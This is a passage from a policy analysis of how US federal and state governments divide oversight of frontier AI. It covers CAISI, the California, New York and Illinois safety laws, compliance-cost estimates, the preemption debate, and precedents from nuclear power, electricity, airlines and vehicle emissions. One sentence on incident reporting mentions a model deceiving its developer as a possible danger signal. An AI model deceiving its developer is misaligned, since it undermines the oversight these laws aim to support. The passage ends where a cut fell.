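CAISI has also become less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP story as carried by ABC News, quotes critics who fear that officials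 could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

California will keep many of its records confidential too. Its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature a yearly report on safety incidents, starting January 1, 2027. CalMatters notes that the report will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which models were involved. Cal OES must also leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or national security. But anyone can read what SB 53 requires of a developer, and legislators can change the law if they dislike the results.

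### Harm that crosses state lines

The White House's March 2026 framework argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "inherently interstate". The policy concern is that a state legislature answers only to its own residents, so it may ignore the costs and benefits of its rules for everyone else. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* replies that interstate effects are a reason for Congress to act but do not show that states should be barred from acting. That can be true even if state legislatures do neglect the effects of their rules on other states.

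A hypothetical state has 12 percent of a model's users and is considering a safety rule that would change the model nationwide. Its residents would receive 12 percent of the safety benefit. One possible rule, Rule A, costs $100 million a year and prevents $300 million in expected damage, so it is worth having nationally. Another, Rule B, costs $300 million a year and prevents $100 million in expected damage, so it is not. The state adopts a rule if its own residents gain more than they lose.

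| Rule | State's share of the cost | Cost to the state | Benefit to the state | State's decision | Best decision for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | $12 million | $36 million | Adopt | Adopt |
| A | 50% | $50 million | $36 million | Reject | Adopt |
| B | 12% | $36 million | $12 million | Reject | Reject |
| B | 2% | $6 million | $12 million | Adopt | Reject |

The state decides correctly when its share of the costs equals its share of the benefits, even though most of both fall elsewhere. It regulates too little when its share of the costs is larger than its share of the benefits, perhaps because the developers' employees and taxes are there. It regulates too much when developers and their shareholders are mostly in other states. A state with a share *c* of the costs and a share *b* of the benefits will adopt a rule only if total benefits divided by total costs exceed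 *c/b*. The right threshold for the country is 1, but the state's threshold is about 4.2 in the second row and about 0.17 in the fourth.

The cost of enforcement gives states another reason to regulate too little. Suppose the state in the first row also had to spend $30 million a year on an agency to enforce Rule A. Its total cost would be $42 million against a benefit of $36 million, so it would reject the rule even though the rule would still save the country $170 million. The state might also wait for another state to adopt the rule, which would protect both for free. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by charging developers for the cost of administering their laws.

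California is home to most of the leading developers, so by this reasoning it will be too lenient, while New York and Illinois are more likely to be too strict. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Illinois's audit requirement, the first in any state, fit that prediction, but California's November recommendations go further than any state law in force. Fear of a disaster, or a governor's wish to lead the country, can outweigh the local economic interest.

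In writing a federal law, Congress would consider the costs and benefits in all fifty states, which is an advantage if it weighs them fairly. It would still tend to ignore harm to people abroad. Companies could also persuade Congress through lobbying to give their costs more weight than the public's safety, and a mistake in a federal ceiling would apply in every state.

### China and one voice abroad

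Trump himself makes the argument about rivalry with China. In November 2025 he called for one federal standard instead of dozens of local laws, so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, an article in the free-market magazine Reason, recounts his call and agrees that state rules threaten the industry's growth.

The argument about China depends on state laws slowing American developers enough to matter. Bullock judged in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers, though he accepted that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group of researchers, notes "striking advances" in mathematics and coding in the year after SB 53 passed. There was no obvious slowdown, though progress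 might have been faster without the law. The argument is stronger against California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, which would directly limit research that could decide which country leads.

Rivalry with China can also justify stricter rules. If Chinese spies stole a frontier model's weights, China would gain the model without paying to train it, so a requirement to protect weights would help preserve the American lead. The federal government is much better at catching foreign spies than any state is. Yet Trump said in September that he preferred "tremendous self-regulation", with the Justice Department and the FBI dealing with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). He is therefore arguing mainly for fewer rules from either government, and only secondarily for federal ones.

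The White House also cites foreign policy as a reason to keep states out of AI development. Only the federal government can make a treaty limiting dangerous training runs, and other countries would want its promise to bind the whole United States. This would be a strong reason for federal control if such a treaty were close. CAISI's official task abroad is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which concerns market access more than catastrophe. State laws may also influence other countries. Ziosi expects other governments to face many of the questions California is now working through, such as how to confirm that developers have tested a model before releasing it.

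### The power to withdraw a model

Anthropic itself wants a statute that would let the federal government block unsafe deployments, and the June 2026 export order against the company showed how quickly federal officials can act. A state would have trouble acting as broadly, because a court might limit a state order to that state's residents while the model kept running everywhere else. Federal authority is clearly better for dealing with a model that is already helping attackers across the country.

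The June episode was less encouraging about how officials make decisions. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the tests seem to have mattered little. According to the Governor of California, the state's November proposal for emergency shutdowns would also require developers to prepare shutdown plans in advance and have them verified. This preparation would help whichever government ordered a shutdown.

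### Emergency response

State agencies would have to respond to many of the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, such as a chemical attack or a power grid failure. California and Illinois therefore have incident reports sent to their emergency-management agencies. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), argues that voluntary disclosure has been too inconsistent and that mandatory reports are needed to give the government and the public timely information. Cal OES runs a portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially.

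California's ordinary 15-day reporting deadline is too slow for an emergency, and when death or serious injury is imminent, the developer may warn another suitable authority instead of Cal OES. The reports will probably be more useful for spotting a pattern of near misses before a disaster than for responding to one.

Spotting such a pattern takes different skills from organizing an evacuation, because someone has to judge whether a model's deception of its developer is a sign of danger. Cal OES has begun to acquire that expertise, since one of Ziosi's co-authors now works there. But the Carnegie report treats how to sort incident reports as an open question for California, and says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. New York and Illinois will not start receiving reports until January 1, 2027, so their agencies have no track record to judge.

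The states can borrow expertise. Newsom's November recommendations drew on four outside advisers, including Rob Reich of Stanford, a former senior adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). California is also building a system of independent organizations to assess models. Private assessors could do much of the technical work, but the state would still need enough knowledge to notice when an assessor was careless or too friendly with a developer.

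### Speed and room to experiment

State officials in both parties say they cannot wait for Congress. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Democrat Jeff Jackson and Republican Derek Brown, launched a joint AI task force. "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," Jackson said (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*). That month 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws. State legislators had made a similar argument in June 2025, when 260 of them, from every state, opposed the proposed moratorium. Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, was one of the organizers.

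Despite the numbers behind them, these appeals are limited evidence of officials' views on catastrophic risk. The attorneys general stressed the danger to children, and their other joint letters that year concerned chatbots and fake pornographic images. A Republican official may want to protect teenagers from chatbots without wanting the state to supervise frontier training. Tennessee's Ken Yager ended up in roughly that position when he kept his chatbot rules and dropped his frontier rules.

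The claim about speed is true of Congress. Transformer reported in July that disagreement over preemption had left the Great American AI Act almost no chance of passing before the new Congress takes office. California produced detailed recommendations two months after Newsom's September order. The president can act faster than either, as the export order showed, but without a statute his policy can change just as quickly. The deadlock in Congress may not last, since Bullock told Transformer that a frightening incident could suddenly produce interest in strengthening CAISI.

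States can also try rules before the whole country adopts them. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, including federal policy. This is a good reason to keep the laws for now, but the evidence will be limited. The three statutes are so similar that comparing them will reveal little about which approach works best, apart from differences such as Illinois's audits. Much of the evidence will stay confidential. Because mass-casualty disasters are rare, several years without one would not show that the laws had worked. Researchers will have to rely on smaller signs, such as whether companies report near misses and whether auditors catch broken promises.

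### A second regulator as insurance

Newsom now defends state power largely by arguing that the federal government has failed. When he released the November recommendations, he accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, worries that the White House could use its informal control over releases to reward some companies and punish others. Governors have a broader concern about centralizing AI regulation, and the National Governors Association responded to the White House framework by stressing the role of local governments in dealing with the early risks of new technologies, according to the National Law Review.

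Several Republicans in Congress also distrust central control. Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed adding preemption to the 2025 defense bill because they saw it as federal overreach. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley also resisted the addition.

CAISI's silence since June strengthens the insurance argument. If the administration ignores a warning, a state that has received the same information can still investigate, fine the developer or release whatever information the law allows. But state oversight is a much less useful backup if it fails for the same reason as federal oversight. CAISI and the state agencies all depend heavily on what developers choose to test and report, so one misleading assessment could lead all of them to the wrong conclusion. Illinois's auditors will be a more independent check because they can see the company's unredacted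 documents.

A second regulator protects against rules that are too weak, but not against rules that are too strict. A state can add stronger rules to weak federal ones, but a more relaxed federal policy does not help a developer facing strict state rules unless it preempts them. People who think catastrophe is the greater danger will therefore value having two regulators more than people who fear losing useful technology.

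### What companies and scholars want

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would prefer a federal standard, but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. Reason suspects Anthropic of self-interest, since large companies can afford lawyers to follow many state laws and small rivals can't. That is more convincing for state AI laws in general than for SB 53, which reserves its strictest requirements for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

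OpenAI has put more weight on federal oversight. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or had joined the European Union's code of practice. It has since urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Without that support, OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have replaced a mandatory state rule with a voluntary agreement that a small federal office had no power to enforce.

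The investor a16z wants Congress to govern model development and the states to punish harmful uses within their borders. This would stop one state from setting safety rules for the whole country. But if Congress preempted the state laws before writing its own, there would be no mandatory rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk. Punishing a harmful use after a mass-casualty attack would also come too late for the victims.

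Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks Congress should decide how it wants to regulate a subject before preempting state laws, and then displace only the state rules on that subject. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers, for example, could replace the matching parts of SB 53 without affecting state laws on self-driving cars. He objects to preempting first and regulating later because it would stop everyone from learning which state rules work, and would remove much of the pressure on Congress to act. He suggests that preemption might last two years, because AI changes so fast.

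Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, proposed a broader trade in 2025, while he was at the Foundation for American Innovation. As Bullock summarizes it, developers would face mandatory federal transparency rules slightly stronger than existing state laws. In return, Congress would preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years. Bullock thinks the mental-health category is much too broad but otherwise considers the proposal a good starting point. Both would have Congress adopt real federal rules when it preempts state laws, and they mostly disagree about how much state law to displace and for how long.

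### Public opinion

Polls show clear support for regulating AI but offer less evidence about which level of government should do it. Just Security notes that they repeatedly find majorities in both parties for regulation even if it slows development. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That wording does not distinguish between Congress and the states, so a supporter of one national standard and a supporter of SB 53 could both have said yes. A question about federal and state control would also need to specify whether Congress would replace the state rules with its own or remove them without a replacement.

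## How much do differing state laws cost developers?

The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws probably cost a large developer a small fraction of its revenue, because their duties mostly overlap. The warning that developers will face fifty sets of rules applies better to state laws on chatbots, hiring and insurance. No careful estimate of the frontier laws' cost appears to exist, and the largest cost figures cited in the debate come from studies of other subjects.

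### Counting the laws

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026, according to *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025.

Such totals vary widely by source. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted only 109 new AI laws enacted by July 1, 2026 (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Laws passed later in the year can explain only part of the gap, since the center's 2025 count rose by just 38 after July. NCSL presumably uses a broader definition. By the center's count, states had enacted slightly fewer AI laws than the 121 they had enacted by the same date in 2025.

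By either count, very few of these laws govern frontier development. In July, Brennen saw only Illinois as poised to enact a frontier law in 2026. New York amended its act in March, and Connecticut gave whistleblower protections to frontier developers' employees without requiring risk assessments, incident reports or audits. Those three measures equal about 1 percent of NCSL's count of 280. Including California's 2025 law, three states regulate how developers manage catastrophic risk, and a fourth, Connecticut, has one narrow provision.

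Most of the other laws concern particular uses of AI. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots that year, at least six on health insurers' use of AI and several on pricing. Some of these laws also apply to frontier developers, because any company that offers a companion chatbot must follow the chatbot laws.

The number of bills introduced is an even worse measure of cost. During the 2025 fight over the moratorium, its supporters often cited more than 1,000 state AI bills. Steven Adler argued in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that neither this claim nor the suggestion that the bills would hobble innovation held up. Dean Ball, who favors broad preemption, called the figure "factually accurate" in *What's up with the States?* but added that it "deserves some nuance".

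### Differences that add work

A developer appears able to comply with all three states' frontier laws at once, usually by following the strictest version of each duty.

| Where the laws differ | What would satisfy all three | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Sending reports to several agencies |
| Safety framework | One document with the detail New York requires | Checking it against three texts |
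| Internal-use summaries | One summary every three months, unless an agency sets another schedule | Three submissions |
| Whistleblower channel | One anonymous channel that meets California's and Illinois's rules | Little |
| Disclosure statement | Separate filings in New York and Illinois | Two forms, two fees and different renewal dates |
| Independent audit | The yearly Illinois audit, from 2028 | The whole audit |

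The laws match closely, including in their whistleblower rules. Illinois requires developers to give monthly updates to employees who report a danger, and so does California, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A developer can therefore use one reporting channel for both states.

Much of the required work also resembles what companies already do or have promised to do. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice, a set of international company commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that all nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. The strictest state proposals failed, and those closer to industry practice became law. A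 developer that has signed the European code must already give European regulators a safety framework, so it can reuse much of that framework in the states.

Illinois's audit requirement is the largest addition. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that it would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection has some merit. Auditors judge only compliance, but an auditor who is unsure what counts as compliance may ask for more evidence than the law requires.

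Enforcement could vary more from state to state than the wording of the laws does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Three attorneys general could each read the same published promise differently, and a careful developer would have to follow the strictest reading.

The state laws could also diverge. New York's office can write new rules, and Michigan and Massachusetts have considered frontier bills of their own. If California later required an audit but refused to accept the one done for Illinois, a developer would have to pay for two audits of the same safeguards. The second audit would be wasteful, but the developer could still comply with both states' laws.

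### Estimates of compliance cost

The most relevant estimate is for a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Joe Biden. The rule would have required companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters to report to the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by AEI, Rinehart (2025) calculates that this is 333 hours per company. At about $100 an hour, the wage California's economists have used for lawyers, that would cost each company roughly $33,500 a year.

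Industry groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the department's estimate much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the first-year hours and got 280, 380 and 1,140. Only one of these was far above the official figure. But official estimates are unreliable and can be too low or too high. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

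Even the highest of these figures is small for the companies with the heaviest duties. If each of the three states' laws cost the example developer $815,500 a year, the total would be about $2.4 million, or 0.5 percent of $500 million in revenue. Overlap between the laws should reduce that total. It excludes the Illinois audit, whose cost nobody seems to have estimated publicly, and the cost of keeping the promises in the framework, though the developer decides what to promise.

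Other estimates come from privacy law. California commissioned economists to study rules under its consumer privacy act, and they estimated that a business would spend 120 hours on its first risk assessment, at a cost of $6,768. Rinehart calculated that this one requirement would cost $8 billion to $12 billion over ten years if all 52,326 businesses under the act had to comply. That total does not apply to frontier laws, which cover only a handful of businesses. The 120-hour estimate is a little more relevant, since both kinds of law require a written risk assessment. But it is probably too low for a frontier developer, because testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes much longer than reviewing how a shop uses customer data.

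Business groups have published much larger numbers. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warned that state rules could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in economic output by 2030. The Chamber took a think tank's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would cut the state's productivity by 1 percent and applied the same decline to the whole country. The Colorado act concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the state replaced it before it took effect. The method also cannot measure the cost of differing laws, because it assumes the same requirements everywhere and would yield the same estimate for a single federal law copied from Colorado's.

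The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, claims that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) attributes $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue. It takes a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and credits the whole gain to preemption, in effect assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy if states kept their laws. The other $39 billion assumes that uniform rules would raise federal contractors' use of AI by 20 percent. The association's latest statement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones 2026), warns of higher compliance costs but does not estimate them.

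The App Association (2025), another trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17 percent of the cost of building a regulated AI system. Applying that percentage from ordinary AI systems to a frontier developer would greatly overstate the burden, because the cost of writing a framework does not rise in proportion to the cost of computing. For an $80 million training run, it would put compliance at almost $14 million.

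None of these studies measures delay, which could matter more than paperwork to companies that release new models every few months. The three frontier laws impose no waiting period, and the Illinois audit is yearly, so developers do not have to wait for an auditor before releasing a model.

### Start-ups below the thresholds

The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) repeats the complaint that a patchwork of state laws favors large companies, and calls the patchwork "an insurmountable barrier to entry" for start-ups. The argument makes sense for laws that apply to companies of every size, since a fixed legal bill takes a larger share of a small company's income.

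Under the frontier laws, a start-up that trains its own frontier model has only the lighter duties until it passes the revenue threshold, and one that builds on another company's model generally has none. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the California law, put the cost of training a model with enough computing to count as frontier in the high tens of millions of dollars, which few early-stage start-ups can afford. That cost will fall as computing gets cheaper, so more small companies will come under the lighter duties.

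The complaint about differing state laws is stronger for AI products than for frontier models. A three-person company with a companion chatbot may have to compare more than a dozen state laws, and Brennen notes that bills with Republican support are more likely to require strict age checks and parental oversight. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, describes chatbots as the "center of gravity" of this year's legislation. In a survey cited by Crenshaw and Richards, 65 percent of small businesses said they worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. Most small businesses use AI rather than develop it, so repealing the three frontier laws would do little to reassure them.

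### Comply everywhere, vary the product or leave

A developer facing different state laws can follow the strictest rule everywhere, offer different versions in different states, or stop serving a state.

Developers can vary a product by state to comply with rules about users, such as age checks. This approach works poorly for the main frontier duties because a developer cannot divide training and security by state. Publishing a weaker framework for Texans would save a developer almost nothing, since it would still have to do the work described in the stronger one.

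Leaving California, New York and Illinois to avoid their AI laws would be expensive for a developer. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, though only about 20 percent of the population, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Lawmakers have an interest in a high figure, and it is unclear how they reached this one. If it is right, a developer with $500 million in annual American revenue would give up about $200 million a year by leaving all three. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, compliance would have to cost more than $20 million a year before leaving made sense. If the states' market share only matched their share of the population, the threshold would still be $10 million. A developer based in California would also still be subject to that state's law if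 it stopped selling there.

Most developers will therefore probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Dunne (2026) expects this in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, comparing it to the European Union's privacy law, which many global companies followed worldwide instead of running separate systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that rules spread this way when a large market with capable regulators adopts strict standards, its customers cannot easily move away, and companies cannot easily divide their product. The three states meet most of these conditions, but it is least certain whether their regulators are able to judge frontier models.

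### A national standard made by three states

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine both describe the three laws as a de facto national standard. OpenAI, which had opposed similar efforts, supported the Illinois bill. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told a state Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that aligned state laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". According to Engine, OpenAI has called this approach reverse federalism.

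On a favorable reading, three legislatures have done much of what Congress could not by choosing the same definitions and thresholds, so developers have one main set of duties to learn. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. Companies that support a law they must comply with can probably bear its costs, although they may also hope to prevent a stricter one.

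The objection is that about 80 percent of Americans had no vote for the legislators who wrote these rules. Crenshaw and Richards complain that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws" wherever they are based. A state can also make the rules that developers follow nationwide stricter, but not looser. Illinois, with about 4 percent of the population, added an audit that will shape how developers work everywhere, and Texas cannot cancel it by passing a more relaxed law. Texans who dislike the audit can ask Congress to preempt it, but they need a national majority, whereas Illinois needed only its own legislature and governor.

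Supporters can reply that Illinois legislators bind companies that choose to do business there, and that Texas can still make its own rules for them. Large states have long influenced products sold elsewhere, and the Supreme Court accepted such effects in the pork case. The frontier laws also take little from people in other states, who keep the same models and can read the published safety documents. The objection would be much stronger if California capped recursive self-improvement or ordered a model shut down nationwide, because Texans could then lose a product because of officials they cannot vote out.

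## How were earlier technologies divided between Washington and the states?

Congress has usually overridden state rules on new technologies one narrow category at a time, when federal rules were already written or promised. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for exclusive federal control of a catastrophic risk, but states kept enough authority to block new plants.

| Technology | Who acted first | Did harm cross state lines? | Federal rules when states lost power | What states kept |
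|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Federal government | Potentially, through radiation | Licensing of every reactor | Need, cost, rates, land use, mining on private land |
| Electricity | Cities, then states | Mainly as higher or lower bills | None in 1927; wholesale regulation from 1935 | Retail sales, most power plants |
| Airlines | States | Yes, since flights do | Fare and route controls, which Congress was removing | Airport zoning, liability for luggage |
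| Vehicle emissions | California | Some; the worst smog was local | First national standards, issued in 1966 | California's own standards, with federal permission |
| Chemical plant security | States | Possibly, near a border | Standards from 2007, but no general displacement | Stricter rules that do not conflict with federal law |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then federal officials and Cambridge, Massachusetts | Feared, but not observed | Guidelines for federally funded work; no displacement | All their existing powers |

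### Nuclear power

The states never controlled nuclear technology. The federal government developed it as a weapon and kept a monopoly until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and own reactors under federal licenses. The government still owned the enriched fuel until 1964. The licensing system existed before the industry, since the first large American power reactor did not start up until 1957.

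Congress gave its reasons for federal control of atomic energy in findings now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It called atomic energy "vital to the common defense and security" and relied on "possible interstate damage" from accidents to bring reactors under its commerce power. There was also a practical reason for federal control, since few people outside the federal program and its contractors could judge whether a reactor was safe.

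States already had experience with the economics of power plants. By 1920, many had utility commissions that decided whether a region needed more electricity and what customers should pay. A reactor raised the same questions as a coal plant, and it also used local land and water. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore left existing authority over the generation and sale of electricity in place. Federal regulators did not consider whether a reactor was a good investment, so that decision fell to the states.

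In 1959 Congress let the states take back some responsibility for regulating radioactive materials. Under the U.S. Code, a governor can sign an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the state to regulate materials such as medical isotopes, if the state's program is adequate and compatible with the federal one. The commission must keep control of reactors and exports, and it can suspend an agreement in an emergency that the state has failed to contain. Most states have signed. Congress could offer a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which state inspectors would apply a federal standard and a federal agency could step in.

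### California's ban on new reactors

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Spent fuel was filling the storage pools at reactors, and a plant with a full pool might have to close. Two utilities sued, arguing that the state was really regulating nuclear safety.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on reactors but accepted much of the utilities' argument. The majority agreed that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, apart from limited powers that Congress had given to the states. California could not ban reactors because it thought them dangerous, and it could not, for any reason, regulate how a company built or ran one. The ban could survive only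 if it had a purpose other than safety.

The evidence of California's purpose was mixed. A committee of the state assembly had called the waste problem "largely economic", because nobody could predict the cost of storage or the risk of shutdowns. But the legislature had passed the ban as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure whose text mentioned harm to California's land and people. Justice Byron White accepted the state's economic explanation without trying to find its true motive. He wrote that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that California could have stopped new reactors anyway by rejecting each one on economic grounds. He added that Congress could respond if a state misused that power.

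White also found no conflict with federal licensing. A license meant a plant was safe enough to build, but did not require anyone to build it. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, though not "at all costs". Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state could refuse new reactors even because it feared accidents.

The country still has no permanent disposal site for spent commercial fuel, and no utility has begun building a nuclear plant in California since the ruling.

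### A state's motive after *Virginia Uranium*

The Supreme Court considered motive again in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, about 119 million pounds of ore, but Virginia had banned uranium mining. Federal law does not regulate conventional mining on private land, but it does regulate milling, which extracts usable uranium from the ore, and the storage of the radioactive waste left by milling. The company said Virginia had banned mining because it feared milling and waste storage.

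The Supreme Court upheld the ban, six to three, but no opinion won a majority. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act gives federal regulators power only after ore has left the ground. He argued that courts should generally consider what a state did, not why, because searching for hidden motives invites speculation. The California case was different, he wrote, because it concerned building reactors, which is at the center of federal authority.

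Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, agreed that states had authority over mining, whatever Virginia's reasons. She thought Gorsuch's warning against examining motives went further than the case required, and accepted that courts may sometimes need to examine a state's purpose.

Writing for the three dissenters in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (reproduced by Counsel Stack), Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a state may not use a subject it controls to indirectly regulate one it doesn't. He said California had at least offered an economic reason for its ban, while Virginia had offered no reason unrelated to the safety of milling and waste. Hammond (2019) concluded in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted* that the proper role of a state's purpose remained unclear.

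This uncertainty would matter if Congress made the safety of frontier training exclusively federal but left electricity and land use to the states. SB 53 would be easy to challenge because its stated purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. But suppose Illinois refused permits for very large data centers and cited the price of electricity. *Pacific Gas* would support the state even if some legislators were actually worried about rogue models. A judge who followed Gorsuch would ask only whether the permit rule regulated the safety of training, while one who followed Roberts would also require a credible reason unrelated to AI safety. A federal safety law might therefore end state safety rules but still let states block data centers.

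### Electricity

Cities were the main regulators of electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907, as Bullock recounts. Early systems used direct current, which had to come from a generator no more than a few miles away. Alternating current let companies sell power over much longer distances, including across state lines.

One such sale led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927). In 1917 a Rhode Island company had agreed to supply the Attleboro company, just over the Massachusetts line, at a fixed rate for 20 years. The Attleboro company dismantled its own generating plant. By 1924 the Rhode Island company was losing money on the contract, so the state's commission approved a higher rate to protect the seller's Rhode Island customers.

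The Court held that this was a direct burden on interstate commerce, reasoning that if Rhode Island could raise the price to help its residents, Massachusetts could lower it to help its own. Only Congress could regulate the sale, and Justice Louis Brandeis pointed out in dissent that it had not done so. He added that Attleboro took less than 3 percent of the company's electricity, while more than 70,000 customers in Rhode Island depended on the rest.

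Congress left the price of such sales unregulated for another eight years. The Federal Power Act of 1935 then gave a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States kept authority over sales to the final customer and over most decisions about building power plants.

That boundary was still causing lawsuits 81 years later. In 2016 Maryland lost a case 8–0 over its program to encourage new power plants, because the program intruded on federal control of wholesale rates, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*. The same year, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) upheld federal rules on paying customers to use less power at busy times. The rules governed the wholesale market but also affected how much people bought at retail. A line between AI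 development and AI use would probably need similar interpretation, since a safeguard trained into a model also affects what its users can do.

### Airlines

Connecticut passed the first state aviation law in 1911, and federal safety regulation began in 1926. Military and civilian planes continued to fly under separate rules, and a series of collisions led Congress to create a single aviation agency in 1958. The case for uniform rules was unusually strong in aviation, because pilots on a collision course need to follow the same ones.

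From 1938, a federal board controlled the fares and routes of airlines that flew between states, but not those of airlines that stayed within one. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas often charged much less. Their lower fares helped persuade Congress to remove most of the federal controls in 1978. The deregulation act also barred states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, so that they could not replace the federal controls with their own.

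The act's bar on state laws was narrow compared with everything states did about aviation. Bullock lists state laws that the act left in place, including those on airport zoning, maneuvering an airplane on a public highway, and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. He also uses airport noise to show why Congress could not have divided authority at the start. A few years after the first flight, there were no jets or large airports, so nobody could have sensibly decided who should control the noise. Courts, Congress, agencies and local governments worked that out over decades.

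### Vehicle emissions

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case and other states didn't need to copy it. When New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits, the industry asked for national standards, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Congress authorized them in 1965 and displaced state standards for new cars in 1967.

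California kept the right to seek a federal waiver to set its own vehicle emission standards because it had regulated emissions before other states did. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, but not write their own. Carmakers therefore had to meet at most two sets of standards, and California could keep testing stricter ones. A frontier AI law could likewise let one state go beyond the federal rules and limit other states to choosing between that state's rules and the federal ones.

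The waiver also left California dependent on federal goodwill. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled three of California's waivers, and the state sued. Congress can revoke such a privilege much more easily than it can change the constitutional limits on its own power.

### Chemical plant security

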